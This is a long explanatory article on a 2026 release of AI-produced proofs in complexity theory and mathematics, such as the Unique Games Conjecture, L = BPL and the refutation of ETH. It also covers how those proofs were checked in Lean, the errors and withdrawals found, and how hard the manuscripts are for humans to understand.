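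The 0.878 limit doesn't depend on these shortcuts, because it already follows from the Lean proof and the older human work. But they could be easier to learn from, and they suggest how the model arrived at the conjecture. Xie found in OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning that the prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programs, and that the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous results in the release, came up as a step towards the answer.

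### The new code and its noise test

The proof starts from 3SAT, one of the first problems shown to be NP-hard. You have n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and you satisfy it by putting at least one of the three in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

The model's proof translates any 3SAT problem into a unique game. If the 3SAT problem has a solution, there must be a way to satisfy nearly all of the game's constraints. If the problem has no solution, satisfying more than a tiny share must be impossible. A fast way to tell the two kinds of game apart would then solve 3SAT.

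Translations like this usually rely on a code that stores each value in a long, redundant table. The constraints apply the noise test by comparing entries of the table before and after small random changes. A table that correctly encodes a value should hardly ever fail, and any table that passes reasonably often should contain enough information to recover a solution. Getting both properties at once had been very hard with unique constraints.

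Xie describes the new code as a function C that turns a long string of bits into a shorter one.

- If you add a short string k to the input, the output changes by exactly k. Each constraint therefore still leaves only one permitted value.
- The noise is a random string added to the input. It rarely changes the output of C, so an honest table passes nearly every time.
- A parity check adds up some chosen bits and records whether the total is odd or even. Any large enough collection of independent parity checks notices the noise at least an eighth of the time.

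Because of the last property, a table that passes the test can't depend on many independent parities. An existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra applies to such tables and yields a solution to the original problem.

C can't consist of parity checks alone, because then C itself would detect the noise. The model built C from products of bits, then nested copies of the construction inside one another. It kept the simpler test and changed the noise. Earlier researchers had tried to fix the same problem by making the test more complicated, but couldn't fit the result into the rest of the proof.

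Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction "a completely new bizarre code" and found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help. She thinks a proof using a more natural code may still exist.

The translation is extremely inefficient. As the permitted noise shrinks, the number of values per variable grows like a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), and so does the exponent of n in the bound on the translation's running time. Some inefficiency was expected. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for nearly satisfiable unique games that is much faster than trying every assignment. Combined with a compact translation, that algorithm would solve 3SAT far faster than researchers thought possible.

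Xie records 475 Lean files that cover the full statement of the conjecture. They include new formalizations of several large theorems that the proof builds on, such as the PCP theorem, the starting point for most results on the hardness of approximation.

Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. This is almost certainly the theorem in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026). In a 4-to-1 game, a value on one side of a constraint can go with up to four values on the other. Fei, Minzer and Wang proved that it is NP-hard to tell games where you can satisfy every constraint from games where you can satisfy almost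 none. The same would be false for unique games, because a perfect solution is easy to find when one exists.

One consequence is that even if a network can be coloured with three colours, it is NP-hard to colour it with a thousand, or with any other fixed number. OpenAI's release includes one family on the same colouring problem and another titled "Perfect completeness for 2-to-1 games". A 2-to-1 game is more restrictive, so the second family, if correct, goes further than the human result.

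### Do random bits save memory?

Suppose a computer has a map of a million points and the links between them, and must find out whether a route leads from one point to another. The obvious method is to explore the map and mark each point it visits, but the marks alone take a million bits of memory. How much can a computer do with far less memory?

Computer scientists say a problem is solvable in logarithmic space, or in L, if a program can solve it using memory that grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the size of the input. The input doesn't count toward this memory, because the program can only read it. Storing one position on the map takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The program can therefore remember little more than a few positions and counters.

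Random bits help a lot here, because a program can start at the first point and follow links at random. If the two points are connected and every link runs both ways, the program will probably reach the second point within about n³ steps. It has to store only its current position and a step counter, about 80 bits in all. It might miss a connection, but repeating the walk can make that risk as small as you like.

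BPL is the class of problems that a program can solve in logarithmic space with random bits, as long as it is right at least two thirds of the time. In RL, the program can be wrong in only one direction. The walk, for example, can miss a connection but never report one that doesn't exist. Every problem in L is also in BPL, because a program can ignore its random bits. The open problem was whether every problem in BPL is also in L.

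Omer Reingold showed in 2005 that the map problem doesn't need randomness. His algorithm effectively turns the map into one where connected points are about log n steps apart, then tries every short route. A short route takes few bits to write down, so the search fits in the memory.

Reingold's method depends on being able to go back along each link. You can also picture any program in BPL as a random walk between the states it can be in, but most of its links go only one way. One-way links can make a random walk take much longer. For example, if you toss a coin at each point on a chain of 60 links to decide between moving forward and returning to the start, getting to the end takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps on average.

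For general programs, the best earlier methods without randomness needed almost (log n)^(3/2) bits of memory. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 90 bits for the map instead of 20. The model proved that L = RL = BPL, so a constant multiple of log n bits is always enough.

Much of the earlier work used pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that affects the program's output in nearly the same way as real coin tosses. You can then remove the randomness by trying every short string. But a well-known generator by Noam Nisan needs a short string of about (log n)² bits, which doesn't fit in the available memory.

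According to Xie's summary, the model refined the map of program states so that each step carries little weight, then estimated the outcome by sampling, without using a generator. All the samples share one string of about log n bits. The calculation is recursive and would normally run out of space, so it borrows memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards.

Xie lists a Lean formalization for this family. The theorem doesn't settle whether a program in L can find routes on every map with one-way links, including those where a random walk would fail. It also leaves open P versus BPP, the larger question of whether randomness ever makes algorithms substantially faster. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted L = BPL, although a group of researchers worked on proving it.

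### Multiplying faster than n log n

A Fourier transform takes n numbers and produces n new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. Calculating each sum separately takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits the list into its even and odd positions, transforms each half the same way and combines the results in about n steps. You can halve the list about log₂ n times, so the total is about n log n steps. For a million numbers, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

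The same idea speeds up multiplying n-digit whole numbers, because you can treat the digits as a list. The school method takes about n² steps. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen came close to n log n steps in 1971 and conjectured that n log n was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019.

Nobody had proved that n log n is the best possible for either problem, but there was some evidence for the Fourier transform. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern studied methods that only add numbers and multiply them by constants no larger than one. He showed that each step can at most double the factor by which a calculation stretches volumes. The Fourier transform of n numbers stretches volumes by a factor of n^(n/2), so these methods need at least (n/2) log₂ n steps. A faster method has to use large constants or some other kind of step.

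Two manuscripts in the release claim running times below n log n, one for exact Fourier transforms and the other for multiplication. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of 9s is approximate.

If we take his 13 nines literally, the new method cuts the running time for a list of a billion numbers by about one part in three trillion. To halve the running time, log₂ n would have to be 2^(10 trillion), so the list's length would have too many digits to write down. These figures ignore constant factors, which are probably worse for the new method.

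The size of the saving matters less for theory. If the manuscripts are correct, n log n is not a natural limit, and nobody knows what the real one is. Matrix multiplication offers a precedent. The usual method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and columns. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers gradually reduced it to about 2.371.

The model proved the 9/4 limit in 13 pages, with a Lean formalization. The limit is a much larger improvement than the one for Fourier transforms, but it isn't practical either. Xie points out that the argument limits the exponent but doesn't produce a method that would beat existing ones on tables of any particular size.

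### Can a lookup table run any quantum operation?

In 2007, Aaronson and Kuperberg asked whether a suitable lookup table, called an oracle, would make every quantum operation fast. Without one, most operations are slow because they have no short description. An operation on n qubits corresponds to a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid of numbers, which has over a million entries for ten qubits.

For an ordinary computer, the answer is obviously yes. The table lists the correct output for each input, and the computer looks it up.

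A quantum computer, too, can look up instructions for preparing the right output state, but it then has both the input and the output. It has to erase the input, because a leftover copy would spoil the interference between different inputs that quantum computing depends on. Erasing it requires working out which input belongs to the output, which amounts to running the operation in reverse and is as hard as the original problem.

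Most specialists expected a negative answer, and the known results also pointed that way. The best general method needed about 2^(n/2) lookups, or 2⁵⁰ for 100 qubits. In 2023 Alex Lombardi, Fermi Ma and John Wright showed that a single lookup isn't always enough. But nobody had ruled out a method that uses, say, n² lookups. Simple counting couldn't rule it out, because a table whose questions are a few times n bits long can hold all the numbers that describe the operation.

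If OpenAI's manuscript is right, any quantum operation can be carried out in polynomial time with the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers, so the difficulty lies in working out those answers.

Aaronson mentions decoding Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that physicists expect black holes to give off. Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued in 2013 that a quantum computer would need an impossibly long time to extract information from it. With the right table, the computer could do this quickly, but without an efficient way to fill in the table, the result doesn't make the decoding any more feasible.

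### The exponential time hypothesis

There are 2ⁿ ways to set n switches in a 3SAT problem, but some algorithms need only about 1.31ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that for some number c above 1, perhaps 1.1 or 1.001, no algorithm solves every 3SAT problem in fewer than cⁿ steps. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms.

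OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Самойлова (2026) reported the next day, in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, that Anthropic's model had independently found a refutation at the same time. Neither result belongs to the 372 families.

OpenAI handled this result differently from the earlier ones. It asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand, check and publish it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). They signed no confidentiality agreement and received no payment. Impagliazzo found the first version unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

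OpenAI also checked the result in Lean. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* found that the Lean statement correctly expresses a refutation, though with a slower running time than the paper's. So the model has proved that ETH is false, but the paper's faster running time depends on the written argument.

That running time is 2 to the power of about n × log log n / √(log n), ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks very slowly. It is about 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 switches.

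The improvement is slow because the algorithm works in levels. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's version, each level squares the number of nodes and cuts the relative amount of computation by a constant factor. Repeated squaring reaches n after only about log log n levels. If the factor is √2, these cuts multiply to exactly the √(log n) in the formula.

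In practice, nobody will solve a 3SAT problem faster this way. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The paper on crossover points concludes that algorithms of Anthropic's type can't gain anything on general 3SAT problems below about 2^6,000 switches, whatever parameters they use.

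Some other problems now have algorithms that are faster in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Vertex Cover, which can be translated into 3SAT efficiently enough to keep the speedup. This doesn't work for many problems whose solution must be a connected set of points. A natural way to express connectedness uses about n log n switches, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the speedup.

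Follow-up work has extended the gain to Cluster Editing, the problem of adding or removing as few links as possible to split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. If k changes are enough, the best earlier algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, not counting a part that depends only modestly on the size of the network. ETH implied that no algorithm could be subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) supplies the missing translation from Cluster Editing to 3SAT, which keeps the 3SAT problem small when k is small.

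The greater effect is on theorems that assume ETH is true. Researchers had used that assumption, now known to be false, to show that hundreds of problems have no algorithm much faster than the known ones. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of this work survives with small changes.

They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. They show that SH is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. With ε = 0.01, for example, this rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps. For every such ε, the new algorithms take more steps than this limit once n is large enough, so they don't contradict SH.

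Researchers can also keep using their existing translations from 3SAT. If a translation turns a 3SAT problem of size s into another problem of size about s², the hypothesis rules out any algorithm that solves the second problem in 2^(n^(1/2 − ε)) steps on inputs of size n. The table compares the running times that each hypothesis rules out, where o(n) means any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows.

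| Problem | Excluded by ETH | Excluded by SH |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover with n points | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1 − ε)) |
| A round trip through all n points of a flat network | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2 − ε)) |
| Choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all are linked | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1 − ε)) |

The lower bound in the last row is weaker under SH than under ETH. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps. ETH implied that this was essentially the best possible, but SH is too coarse to rule out an algorithm without the factor of log k in the exponent.

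The refutation does not affect the Unique Games theorem or its consequences, because they depend on P ≠ NP. 许 calls the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP. That claim seems too strong, since an algorithm only just faster than exponential is still very far from a polynomial one.

The group around Williams plans to write a proof that people can read in full, hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026, and meet in person in 2027. No one has proved SH. Brunner and colleagues already discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace it if an algorithm refutes it too.

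## How were the proofs checked, and what errors were found?

By 10 October 2026, 42% of OpenAI's result families had a complete Lean proof. For the others, someone has to check the written argument by reading it, and many of the manuscripts are long and difficult. In the first few days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14, together 2.4% of the 722 it had published. The share with mistakes is almost certainly higher, because few people had read any of the manuscripts closely by then.

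### What a Lean check does

To check that the sum of two even numbers is even, you first define a whole number n to be even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. You then write the formal statement that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, so is m + n.

In the proof, you write m as k + k and n as l + l, and propose k + l as half of m + n. You then have to show that (k + k) + (l + l) equals (k + l) + (k + l), which only takes reordering the terms.

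A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. It confirms that k + l is a whole number, that each reordering follows from a rule already proved in Lean (such as a + b = b + a), and that the result matches the formal statement. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

People and AIs usually write short commands, such as one for simplifying an expression, and Lean expands each command into these elementary steps. A bug in a command can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks the expanded version.

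The steps eventually lead back to axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three standard ones, including one that lets you choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. Authors can add their own axioms, and a false one would let them prove anything, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

The same command reveals any use of "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of any statement. You can write "sorry" for a difficult step and come back to it later, but a proof that contains it is unfinished. Another shortcut, "native_decide", settles a question by running compiled code, so you have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

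noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files for the ten results OpenAI published in August contain neither shortcut and use only the three standard axioms. The word "sorry" appears only in a separate folder of "challenge" files. The October release also has challenge files, so a quick search for "sorry" could make finished proofs look incomplete.

A challenge file states a theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and a separate file contains the proof. A tool called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda, in case the first has a bug. Xie found that OpenAI had switched this option off in the configurations he inspected, but anyone who downloads the files can switch it on.

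### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Here is an invented example. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
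```

In words, for every whole number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q at most 2. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 101 − 1,009 is 0, and the statement is weaker than it looks. Any two different primes above N meet these conditions if p is the smaller one, so Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is enough to prove the theorem. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but the theorem isn't about twin primes. Replacing the last two conditions with q = p + 2 fixes the statement.

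You can find mistakes like this by trying examples that should fail. The primes 101 and 1,009 are far apart but meet all the conditions for N = 100, so something must be wrong. You can also ask someone who hasn't seen the original conjecture to translate the Lean statement back into English, or you can try to prove an easy consequence of the intended statement.

Another test is whether all of a theorem's assumptions can hold at once in an interesting case. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project where they couldn't. The theorem was about a sequence of random amounts, such as a gambler's winnings in each round of a fair game. Given everything known before a round, the expected winnings from that round are zero. An early Lean version also required the winnings to be known before the round. The expected value of a known amount is the amount itself, so the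 theorem was true but applied only to games where the winnings are zero in every round.

A single wrong letter can cause a mismatch. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey (2022) noticed that a formal problem in an OpenAI blog post gave the function f a formula that belonged to g.

The October release also has at least one mismatch between a manuscript and its Lean version. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles. Qiu and colleagues point out that the Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the formalization. The omission makes the Lean theorem weaker if the manuscript constructs such a shape, because the shape in the Lean version could have more dimensions. If the manuscript starts with such a shape, the Lean theorem is more general and still implies the original.

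Even when people work carefully, their formal statements often don't match the original mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models found mistakes in 11 of 50 theorem statements that a team had translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by 2 October, about one for every seven statements.

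These rates come from different authors and different kinds of problems, so they don't apply directly to OpenAI's statements. They are still a reason to read each statement before relying on the theorem's title.

### How much of the release has a Lean proof?

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results were formalized, or about 156 of the 372 families. Another reported figure is 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Both can be right if most formalized families have only one formalized manuscript, and their alternative proofs and consequences were not formalized. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, puts the share of results formalized at about a third.

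Another figure, about 60% of families, may count every family with any Lean file, even if the file covers only a side result. Xie's survey of 38 prominent families shows how much the counting rule matters.

| Counting rule | Families in Xie's survey | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean label for the main result, and listed in OpenAI's catalogue | 15 | 39% |
| Lean label for the main result, listed or not | 19 | 50% |
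| Lean files for the main result or only for a side result | 24 | 63% |

The first two rows differ because OpenAI's catalogue leaves out four families that have Lean files for their main result, including the one on how closely fractions can approximate π. The 38 families are more famous than the rest, and OpenAI may have formalized famous results first, so none of these shares is an estimate for the whole release.

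The latest dated count of complete proofs is 42%, from 10 October. Quanta's column appeared a month later, but its figure describes the release as of 6 October. The share is probably higher now, because OpenAI promised to keep adding formalizations and Xie's survey already records some changes. For Erdős's conjecture on evenly spaced numbers, Xie at first found only a side result formalized, but a later copy of the repository also linked to a Lean proof of the conjecture itself.

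Some results without a complete Lean proof can't be checked just by reading the manuscript. One, about quantum measurements in six dimensions, depends on a computer calculation with rounded numbers. The manuscript includes an argument that the rounding errors are too small to matter, but a reader also has to trust the software that ran the calculation. Another, in topology, includes about 1,700 lines of calculations and a system with 23,384 unknowns. Xie notes that OpenAI supplied no code for it, so a specialist would have to write their own to check it.

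### Who has checked the results independently?

The zeta function theorem probably has the strongest independent support. Leech and colleagues report that an outsider replicated its Lean check, so you don't have to take OpenAI's word that the proof passes. The definition of the zeta function comes from Mathlib, not from OpenAI. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed the function's theory in Mathlib and formally stated the Riemann hypothesis.

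It matters a lot that the definition comes from a shared library. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Within minutes, a reader pointed to a line labelled as a stub for the zeta function. If a stub replaces the real function, a theorem about it proves nothing about the primes, even if it passes the kernel's check.

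The November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is separate evidence that the October theorem is true for zeta and Dirichlet L-functions. Xie found that OpenAI's Lean configurations refer to a theorem about Hecke L-functions, so the Lean files may cover more of the manuscript than OpenAI's description suggests.

For most other families, there is less evidence from outside OpenAI. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Xie's survey, based on the repository as of 11 October, provides some of that confirmation. He records that the statement appears faithful for 17 of the 19 families whose main result has a Lean label. For Mahler's conjecture he had checked only the symmetric version, and he had not inspected the zeta statement.

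Xie relied on AI readings and didn't run any of the Lean files, so this assessment is weaker than a specialist's review. The files can also be hard for people to read. For example, the proof that random bits don't save memory uses obfuscated names for its Lean definitions. OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations lists the review status as "unchecked".

Some people are also using AI to check the written arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the papers were revised. The eleven include work on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and on unit distances in the plane, so they may come from more than one release.

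The same notes describe an AI-assisted proof about elliptic curves by a mathematician named Nie. Twelve rounds of checks by several AI models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. In another case, three AI reviews passed a repaired proof that still contained an error that invalidated it. These cases come from a discussion of what OSVerify can do, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. They do show that a dozen clean AI reviews can be much weaker evidence than one Lean proof, probably because the models tend to overlook the same things.

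### The withdrawals and revisions

The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, according to Retraction Watch, a construction that the other two used. A wrong sign can invalidate an argument that needs two large terms to cancel, because the terms add up instead.

Retraction Watch links to "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a manuscript about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, on certain eight-dimensional shapes. OpenAI's better-known manuscript on the Hodge conjecture (family 32) doesn't cite any of the withdrawn papers, according to Xie, so the sign error gives no direct reason to doubt it.

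Leech and colleagues call the 14 revisions repairs and say they are normal in research at this level. The revisions and the three withdrawals together make up 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The withdrawals alone make up 0.4%. OpenAI keeps a running record in the repository's history.md file, where readers can check whether a particular manuscript has changed since.

The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only errors that somebody found and OpenAI acted on within a few days. Nobody knows how many of the manuscripts specialists had carefully read by then. If they had read a tenth, finding 17 with problems would suggest about 170 in the whole collection. The first errors people find also tend to be the easy ones, and a gap on page 120 of a long argument could take months to notice.

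The manuscripts with Lean proofs also lower the average error rate. If 162 manuscripts have such proofs and none of the 17 is among them, the rate for the rest is about 3%. This is still a minimum, and OSVerify's results suggest that the true rate of nontrivial mistakes is many times higher.

Most of those mistakes may not matter much, since the main conclusion still held in all eleven preprints with confirmed mistakes. So it's quite possible that most of the unformalized manuscripts contain an error and that most of their theorems are still true. This doesn't help much if you want to use a particular theorem, because you don't know whether an error in its proof would be harmless.

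### How an error spreads

An error in one manuscript also affects any manuscript that relies on it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two others from the release. If each of the three had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct would be 0.9³, or about 73%. For a chain of ten manuscripts, it would be about 35%. If one manuscript in the chain is wrong, the final theorem may still be true, but its proof has a gap until someone finds another argument.

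The chain can also include work by people. One of the two manuscripts behind the result on fractions is about modularity at the prime 2, and Xie notes that this family depends on an August 2026 preprint by Thorne that hasn't been peer reviewed. An error in the preprint could therefore affect a result about algorithms two steps along the chain. Another of OpenAI's counterexamples, in symplectic geometry, depends on several unpublished papers from 2025 and 2026.

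Most of the famous results don't have this problem, at least within the release. Of the 38 families in Xie's survey, only two, on Hilbert's tenth problem and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula, have a main result that clearly relies on manuscripts from other families. In the rest, companion papers usually depend on the main paper rather than the reverse, so an error in a companion leaves the main result intact.

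A complete Lean proof avoids the problem because it includes a proof of every result it uses. This is one reason the Unique Games formalization is so long.

A Lean proof can also take an earlier theorem as an assumption. The kernel then confirms only that the new theorem follows from the earlier one. Readers can tell the two kinds of proof apart only by reading the assumptions in the formal statement, because Lean's list of axioms doesn't include them.

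### Errors in papers by people

Papers by people contain errors too, including peer-reviewed ones. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification using AI. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

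This is about two errors per paper, but probably only among the papers that had errors. Without knowing how many papers had none, you can't calculate an error rate to compare with OpenAI's.

In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers (14%), the AI models found that the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial ones that specialists would fill in without noticing. The *Annals* is one of the most selective journals in mathematics, yet its rate is higher than the 2.4% of OpenAI's manuscripts that changed in the first days. The comparison is rough because the models examined all 50 theorems, while few of OpenAI's manuscripts had received that much attention.

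The larger difference is probably how well people understand the arguments. Hundreds of mathematicians have used the classification for decades, so an important error would probably have caused trouble somewhere. OpenAI's manuscripts were new to everyone at release, and no author could say which steps had been hardest or had nearly failed.

Formalization can also settle doubts about a human proof. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11 is 3 + 3 + 5, for example). The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta, the proof had passed a formal check by 10 November 2026.

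### Faster formalization changes what people need to check

Until 2026, formalizing a major proof could take experts years. In September Anthropic's AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been working on his own formalization of the theorem, expects people to start formalizing new research "on the fly".

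In May Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta. Experts were satisfied with Anthropic's Fermat proof and with Axiom's recent work, which also includes the Stacks Project, a huge textbook on algebraic geometry.

By 2 October, Axiom's program had also produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. At this rate, it seems realistic to formalize most of the roughly 216 families that had no complete Lean proof on 10 October. Even a failed attempt could help by revealing a gap in the manuscript.

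As proofs become easier to produce, checking the statements makes up more of the work left for people. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, people already review each problem's statement, and Comparator checks the submitted proofs automatically.

AI can also help check the formal statements, but it still makes many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements from real projects, along with the original mathematics and the relevant definitions. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, correctly judged whether the statement matched the mathematics in 83% of cases, getting 34 wrong. Always answering "no match" would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra had proposed the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure, so the scores partly measure how often the models agree with Astra.

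Software can also reduce how much a person has to read. The main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, depends on 227 items in total. A tool called Lean Compass picks out the 14 that determine what the theorem means. If those 14 are right, a mathematician doesn't need to read the rest of the code, because the kernel checks it.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a program that translates a paper into Lean and links each formal statement to the sentence it came from, so that the paper's author can confirm the match. The program also lists every condition it had to add and every step it had to repair.

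Some mathematicians now publish this information with their papers. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), for example, comes with a map from its statements to the corresponding Lean theorems and an entry in a public registry called Palomar. The paper also says that the formalization covers only the main theorem and one corollary, and that the earlier results they depend on are proved in Lean rather than assumed.

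## Can mathematicians understand the proofs and build on them?

Mathematicians understood one of the shorter proofs in the release, about Siegel zeros, well enough to rewrite and simplify it within weeks. The longer ones are much harder to read. Even Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the Unique Games Conjecture, needed an AI model to identify the claim at the central step of OpenAI's proof of the conjecture. Other people have built on results from the release, which they could do without understanding the proofs.

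### Knowing that a theorem is true

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². You can check this one step at a time with algebra. Since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², adding the next odd number always gives the next square.

A picture explains more than the algebra, although Lean would accept the algebra without it. Extending a square of n² tiles by one row along two adjacent sides takes n tiles for each side and one for the corner, or 2n + 1 in all. Someone who has seen this picture can teach it to a child and try the same idea on a cube. Extending a cube of n³ blocks by one layer on three faces that meet at a corner takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 equals 4³.

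People can also understand a theorem before anyone has written a proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that his best theorem came to him on the morning of a conference talk. Although the proof felt obvious, he never wrote it down and only mentioned the result at the bottom of his last slide.

By contrast, the 17 million lines of Lean released in November leave no real doubt that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, but few people can say why. Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and put this one last. The first was a blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, which Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written up for human readers as well as in Lean.

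Understanding also has practical uses. Three weeks before OpenAI's release, Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that without it, people can't work out which questions they need answered. A Lean proof settles the question someone posed, even if a slightly different one would have been more useful.

### Reading the Unique Games proof

Moshkovitz read the Unique Games manuscript on the night of the release and sent her impressions to Aaronson, who posted them the next day. She wrote that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Much of it was unclear or didn't make sense to her, and she found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing".

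Her most specific complaint was that the manuscript names earlier results without discussing why they can be used "despite impossibility results", which are theorems showing that certain approaches can't succeed. A specialist who knows those theorems will suspect a mistake as soon as the proof seems to do something they rule out. The Lean proof shows that there is no mistake, but the reader still has to work out how the argument gets around those theorems.

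Moshkovitz also had trouble finding the main claims about the noise test at the centre of the proof. A well-written paper would state in one place how often correct tables pass (completeness) and what passing implies about a table (soundness). She asked GPT-6 Astra for these two statements, and it pieced them together from claims scattered across the manuscript.

This worked as a way into the paper, but an AI's summary can be wrong even when the proof is right, so a reader still has to check the summary against the manuscript or the formal statements. Moshkovitz was also describing a first reading of a single manuscript. She still thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and imagined that mathematics could become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI helps to check and carry out.

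People in other fields had similar trouble. After a quick look, Henry Wilton wrote in his reaction for Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups seemed to "vary wildly in quality" and that it would take months to check and digest the ones he cares about. Aaronson's impression on 7 October was that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

*This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Journals enforce this by sending unclear papers back for revision. Huiberts considers OpenAI's manuscripts a familiar kind of bad work by that standard. She also objects to their poor attribution and to OpenAI spreading 372 results over 719 files.

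### How well do AI models explain their proofs?

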